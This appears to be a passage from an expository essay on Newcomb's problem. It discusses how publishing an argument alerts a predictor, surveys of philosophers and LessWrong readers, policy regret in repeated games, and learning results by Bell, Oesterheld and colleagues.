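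Their method would also help in judging an argument about Newcomb's problem. The inventor may have published her argument because the first few friends who used it did well, and they may just have been lucky. To separate luck from the effect of fame, she would need results from people who used the argument after those friends but before publication.

Unlike the two-box argument, a share strategy becomes less profitable because other investors' trades change prices, and nobody has to predict what any particular investor will do. The strategy then yields less, so even a follower of the causal standard should abandon it if it no longer covers her trading costs. In Newcomb's problem, publication leaves the advantage of two-boxing at exactly $1,000. The losses also differ in size. Returns on the share strategies fell to 42% of their original level on average, while the winnings of the two-box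 argument's users fell to about 11% in the example above.

### An argument that everyone in a group has heard

Sometimes an argument is so popular in a group that a predictor needs to know only whether a player belongs to that group. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) describes a game show in which the oracle Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, seems to work this way. The first contestant, a single working parent, reasons from this record that most people who take one box win the million, so she takes one box and wins it. The second contestant is the philosophy student discussed earlier. Her classmates scoff at taking one box, and she takes both.

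Viger and colleagues side with the first contestant. They accept that if Cassandra's past successes were lucky guesses, players should ignore her record and take both boxes. But if her success was not luck, she must be responding to signs of what each contestant will decide. A rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions fit together over time, so the same psychology influences both the prediction and the choice. They conclude that the choice is not independent of what is in the box.

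They compare a decision to a golf swing. An injured golfer might reason that she should skip the follow-through, since it comes after the ball has left the club and can't affect the shot. If she does this regularly, she will keep hitting bad shots, because the two halves of a swing are one movement.

The golf comparison works for a contestant who plans her choice before the interview. If a golfer intends to stop short, her swing is different even before the club reaches the ball, and Cassandra might likewise detect a contestant's plan to take both boxes. But a contestant who first hears the argument for two boxes after the interview had no such plan to detect. Cassandra may still predict her choice correctly from her background, but then nothing the contestant does after the interview corresponds to the early part of the golfer's swing.

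Neal objects that the student can work out that the opaque box is empty. This also explains why she cannot rely on the 99% record. She is in the same position as a player in the bottom row of the table. The argument's popularity makes her easy to predict, but because she knows this, its popularity also makes two-boxing the better choice for her on the evidential standard.

Professional philosophers would be harder for Cassandra to predict. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.03% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31.19% towards one-boxing, while 30.81% gave some other answer. The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 people skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it.

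If the philosophers who favoured either one-boxing or two-boxing acted on their view, a predictor who expected them all to two-box would be right about only 56% of them, even though both arguments had been in print for 51 years.

People's community may predict their choice in Newcomb's problem better than whether they have heard an argument. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a forum post, reports that among 31 decision theory specialists in an earlier survey of philosophers, 19 favoured two-boxing and 8 one-boxing. In a 2012 survey of readers of the forum LessWrong, 726 chose one-boxing and 78 two-boxing. The post suggests that part of this difference may come from what people had read, since almost all the forum's posts on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it.

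A predictor who knew only a player's group could do quite well with these two groups, provided people acted in line with their answers. But a specialist who knew that the predictor used nothing else would be in the same position as the student.

### An accuracy that stays true when people believe it

Announcing how often a predictor is right can also change what players do. A player who believes the predictor is 90% accurate may take one box, although she would have taken both if she had believed it was guessing. The predictor's accuracy after the announcement may therefore differ from the accuracy measured before it.

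Neal's predictor avoids this by looking for an accuracy figure that remains true when players believe it. R is the accuracy it announces, and A(R) is the best accuracy it can achieve with players who believe R. The announcement can be true only if A(R) is at least R. If A(R) is higher than R, the predictor can add random errors to its forecasts until its accuracy matches R.

There might be no accuracy above 0.5005, the level at which the two standards start to disagree, that the predictor could announce and still achieve. Neal imagines a population in which the predictor achieves only 0.65 after announcing 0.7, only 0.6 after announcing 0.65, and so on down to 0.5. Any announced accuracy high enough to create a Newcomb problem would then be false if players believed it. He thinks this is unlikely. Players who hear a lower figure will probably take both boxes more often, but he sees little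 reason for them to become less predictable.

Suppose instead that A(R) = 0.45 + 0.4R. If the predictor announces 0.9, it achieves 0.81. If it then announces 0.81 to a new group of players, it achieves 0.774. If it keeps doing this, it approaches 0.75, which it can truthfully announce. Whether real players behave more like this or more like Neal's unfavourable example is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between populations.

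Even after finding a suitable figure, the predictor has to persuade the first real players to believe it. Neal suggests that it might need to fake evidence for them. Later players could then rely on the real results of these early games, so their belief would be true and based on true evidence.

A published record of how an argument's users fared can have the same problem. In the earlier example, the book might accurately report that users of its argument had averaged $451,000. If readers took this as a promise about their own winnings, it would be false, because publishing the book alerted the predictor. A promise of $51,000 would remain true but would attract fewer readers.

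### What a different habit would have earned

Computer scientists who study learning from repeated choices usually judge a learner by its regret, which is how much better it would have done by taking the best fixed action in every round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the standard definition of regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to the learner's actions.

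They measure results by losses between 0 and 1. Write f<sub>t</sub> for the loss in round t, which may depend on every choice so far. Let X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>t</sub> be the learner's actual choices and y the fixed alternative. Then, summing over all T rounds:

- Standard regret: Σ f<sub>t</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>t</sub>) − Σ f<sub>t</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>t−1</sub>, y)
- Policy regret: Σ f<sub>t</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>t</sub>) − Σ f<sub>t</sub>(y, …, y)

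Standard regret and policy regret both use the alternative y that would have done best, and both average over any random choices the learner makes. Standard regret assumes that the environment would still have reacted to the learner's actual choices if the learner had done y, while policy regret assumes that the learner did y from the start and the environment reacted to y.

A repeated version of Newcomb's problem makes the difference clear. Suppose the predictor always expects you to do what you did in the previous round. Leaving aside the first round, the results of the two simplest habits, in dollars per round, are:

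| Habit | Winnings | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $0 | $999,000 |

The habitual one-boxer has standard regret because she could have won another $1,000 in any round by secretly taking both boxes. The habitual two-boxer has none, although she would have been far richer if she had habitually taken one box. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can exploit the standard measure. If the environment always responds to some action with the worst possible loss in the next round, the learner can keep repeating that action. The learner then does badly, but its regret stays low because every alternative would have done equally badly in those rounds.

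A learner can't always keep its policy regret low either. Arora and colleagues prove that for any learner there is an environment with unlimited memory in which its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. To construct one, take an action that the learner has some chance p of choosing first. If the learner chooses it, the environment imposes a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it never imposes any loss. Over T rounds, the learner's average total loss is about pT and its standard regret is zero, but it would have lost nothing by always taking some other action.

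Publishing an argument is like that first action if the predictor never forgets it. Later users can't find out from their own results how they would have done if the argument had stayed secret.

Learning is possible if the environment remembers only the last m rounds. The learner can then repeat each choice for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m, and learn only from the batch's average. If its standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its policy regret over T rounds is at most

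τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

If a learner's standard regret grows like the square root of J, a suitable batch length makes its policy regret grow like T<sup>2/3</sup>. This is slower than T, so policy regret per round approaches zero.

In the repeated Newcomb game, the learner might keep each choice for a batch of ten rounds. When it switches from one-boxing to two-boxing, it gets $1,001,000 once and then $1,000 nine times, an average of $101,000. When it switches back, it gets nothing once and then $1,000,000 nine times, an average of $900,000. The learner therefore learns to take one box. These averages happen to be the same as those with a 90% accurate predictor in the ordinary game.

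The causal standard also favours one-boxing here in every round but the last, because each choice affects the next prediction. In Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it, players have no future games to consider, so low policy regret doesn't show that a one-off choice is right.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no standard regret. In the repeated Newcomb game, the habitual one-boxer has no policy regret but does have standard regret, so the answer is no.

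### Learning by trial and error

Driverless cars show how a good record can become unreliable once people know about it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical test in which a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which style it is using. The careful style has fewer accidents and is only a little slower, so it looks better. But once many careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that they rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys then take much longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The paper cites reports of people bullying cautious driverless cars in this way.

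Bell and colleagues study environments in which the reward depends both on what an agent does and on its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability x finds the opaque box full with probability x. The large prize is worth 10 and the small one 5, so the average rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10x
- Two-boxing: 10x + 5
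- The policy as a whole: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each act will find that two-boxing earns 5 more, whatever its policy is. If it one-boxes 90% of the time, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing 14, so it starts to two-box more often. By the time it one-boxes 10% of the time, the rewards have fallen to 1 and 6, but two-boxing still looks better. If the learner settles on any policy, that policy will be to two-box every time, which earns 5.

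This is an instance of a general theorem. It assumes that a learner increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy it settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that it includes only acts that are best given that policy. They also prove that a ratifiable policy exists if small changes in policy produce only small changes in rewards and in what happens next.

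The learner may still never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus without travel costs, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes whichever act currently looks best can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching which city it favors.

A learner that stops trying an act may settle on a policy that is not ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove a weaker result for learners whose estimates need to be accurate only for acts they continue to try. Such a learner can settle on one-boxing because it no longer tries two-boxing often enough to discover that two-boxing would pay more.

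These results depend on what the predictor foresees. In the main model, the predictor knows how often the agent takes both boxes but not when. If an agent that usually one-boxes occasionally tries two-boxing, the opaque box will usually be full, so the agent will credit two-boxing with the large reward. Bell and colleagues note that in many versions of the problem, the predictor instead forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy. If that accuracy is 90%, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing 6, so the same kind of agent will learn to one-box. Trying two-boxing misleads the agent about its long-run rewards only if the predictor fails to foresee each try individually.

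### Testing what an argument promises

Another way to learn from results is to compare them with what each argument led you to expect. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a theory of rational choice around this idea. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each hypothesis that it considers recommends an option and estimates the reward, and they call this estimate a promise. The agent also makes its own estimate before each decision. To count as rational, it has to satisfy two requirements:

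- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

Suppose such an agent repeatedly faces a predictor that is always right about its choice. The hypothesis "take one box and expect $1,000,000" is correct every time. "Take both and expect $1,001,000" overestimates the payoff by $1,000,000 in every test, so the agent learns to reject it. "Take both and expect $1,000" is also correct every time, but the agent doesn't follow it because the expected payoff is lower than from taking one box.

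Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option always gives the agent at least a certain reward when chosen, the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least that high. This requires that one of the agent's hypotheses can identify the option and the reward without too much computation. They conclude that these agents learn to one-box. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards vary unpredictably around a known average, so it applies to a 90% accurate predictor if the agent can't tell when the predictor will be wrong. Neither theorem would guarantee one-boxing against a predictor that knew only how often the agent one-boxed, because one-boxing would then bring high rewards only to an agent that usually did it.

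The theory doesn't define what the agent would have received from options it didn't take, so a one-boxer's record never includes the $1,000 it leaves behind. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends in such problems. A causal theorist can object that the theory leaves out the comparison that the dominance argument depends on.

Testing promises does help detect when an argument has become too well known. In the publication example, suppose a hypothesis recommends the two-box argument and promises $450,000 per use. Each early use brings in $1,000 more than promised, so after 900 early uses the total is $900,000 above what was promised. Each late use falls short by $399,000 on average.

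Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build an agent that would respond to this quickly. It holds an auction among its hypotheses before every decision. The winner pays the amount it promised, receives the reward that follows, and can never bid more than it has. The hypothesis in this example would have about $102,000 left after two late uses, apart from a small allowance that the agent gives every hypothesis, so it could no longer promise $450,000, although the plain average of all 902 uses would still be about that much.

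The theorems guarantee good results only in the long run, without specifying how many bad choices an agent will make first. They also require the agent to do more computation than the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no such agent can stay within a given time limit and also cover every hypothesis computable within that limit, if it continues to face real choices and doesn't always expect the maximum reward.

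An agent's record also depends on which other agents it has played. When two of these agents play each other repeatedly, they can settle close to any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee by sticking to one action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one pair may learn to cooperate, while another pair, equally rational by this definition, learns to cooperate only some of the time. So an agent that has done well by cooperating can't assume it would do as well with a different partner.

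More recent work considers how to learn when no single set of probabilities can be trusted. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem as an example and holds that causal and evidential decision theory both misrepresent its causal structure. Infra-Bayesian agents consider a range of probabilities and plan for the worst case among them.

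A player who doesn't know how much publication has helped the predictor might choose the option with the higher minimum expected payoff. Across the three rows of the publication table, that minimum is $50,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing, so she would take both boxes. But if she thinks there is even a 1% chance that the predictor can detect who accepts the argument, and that otherwise it can detect only who has read it, then on the evidential standard one-boxing is worth $59,000 to her and two-boxing is worth $51,000.
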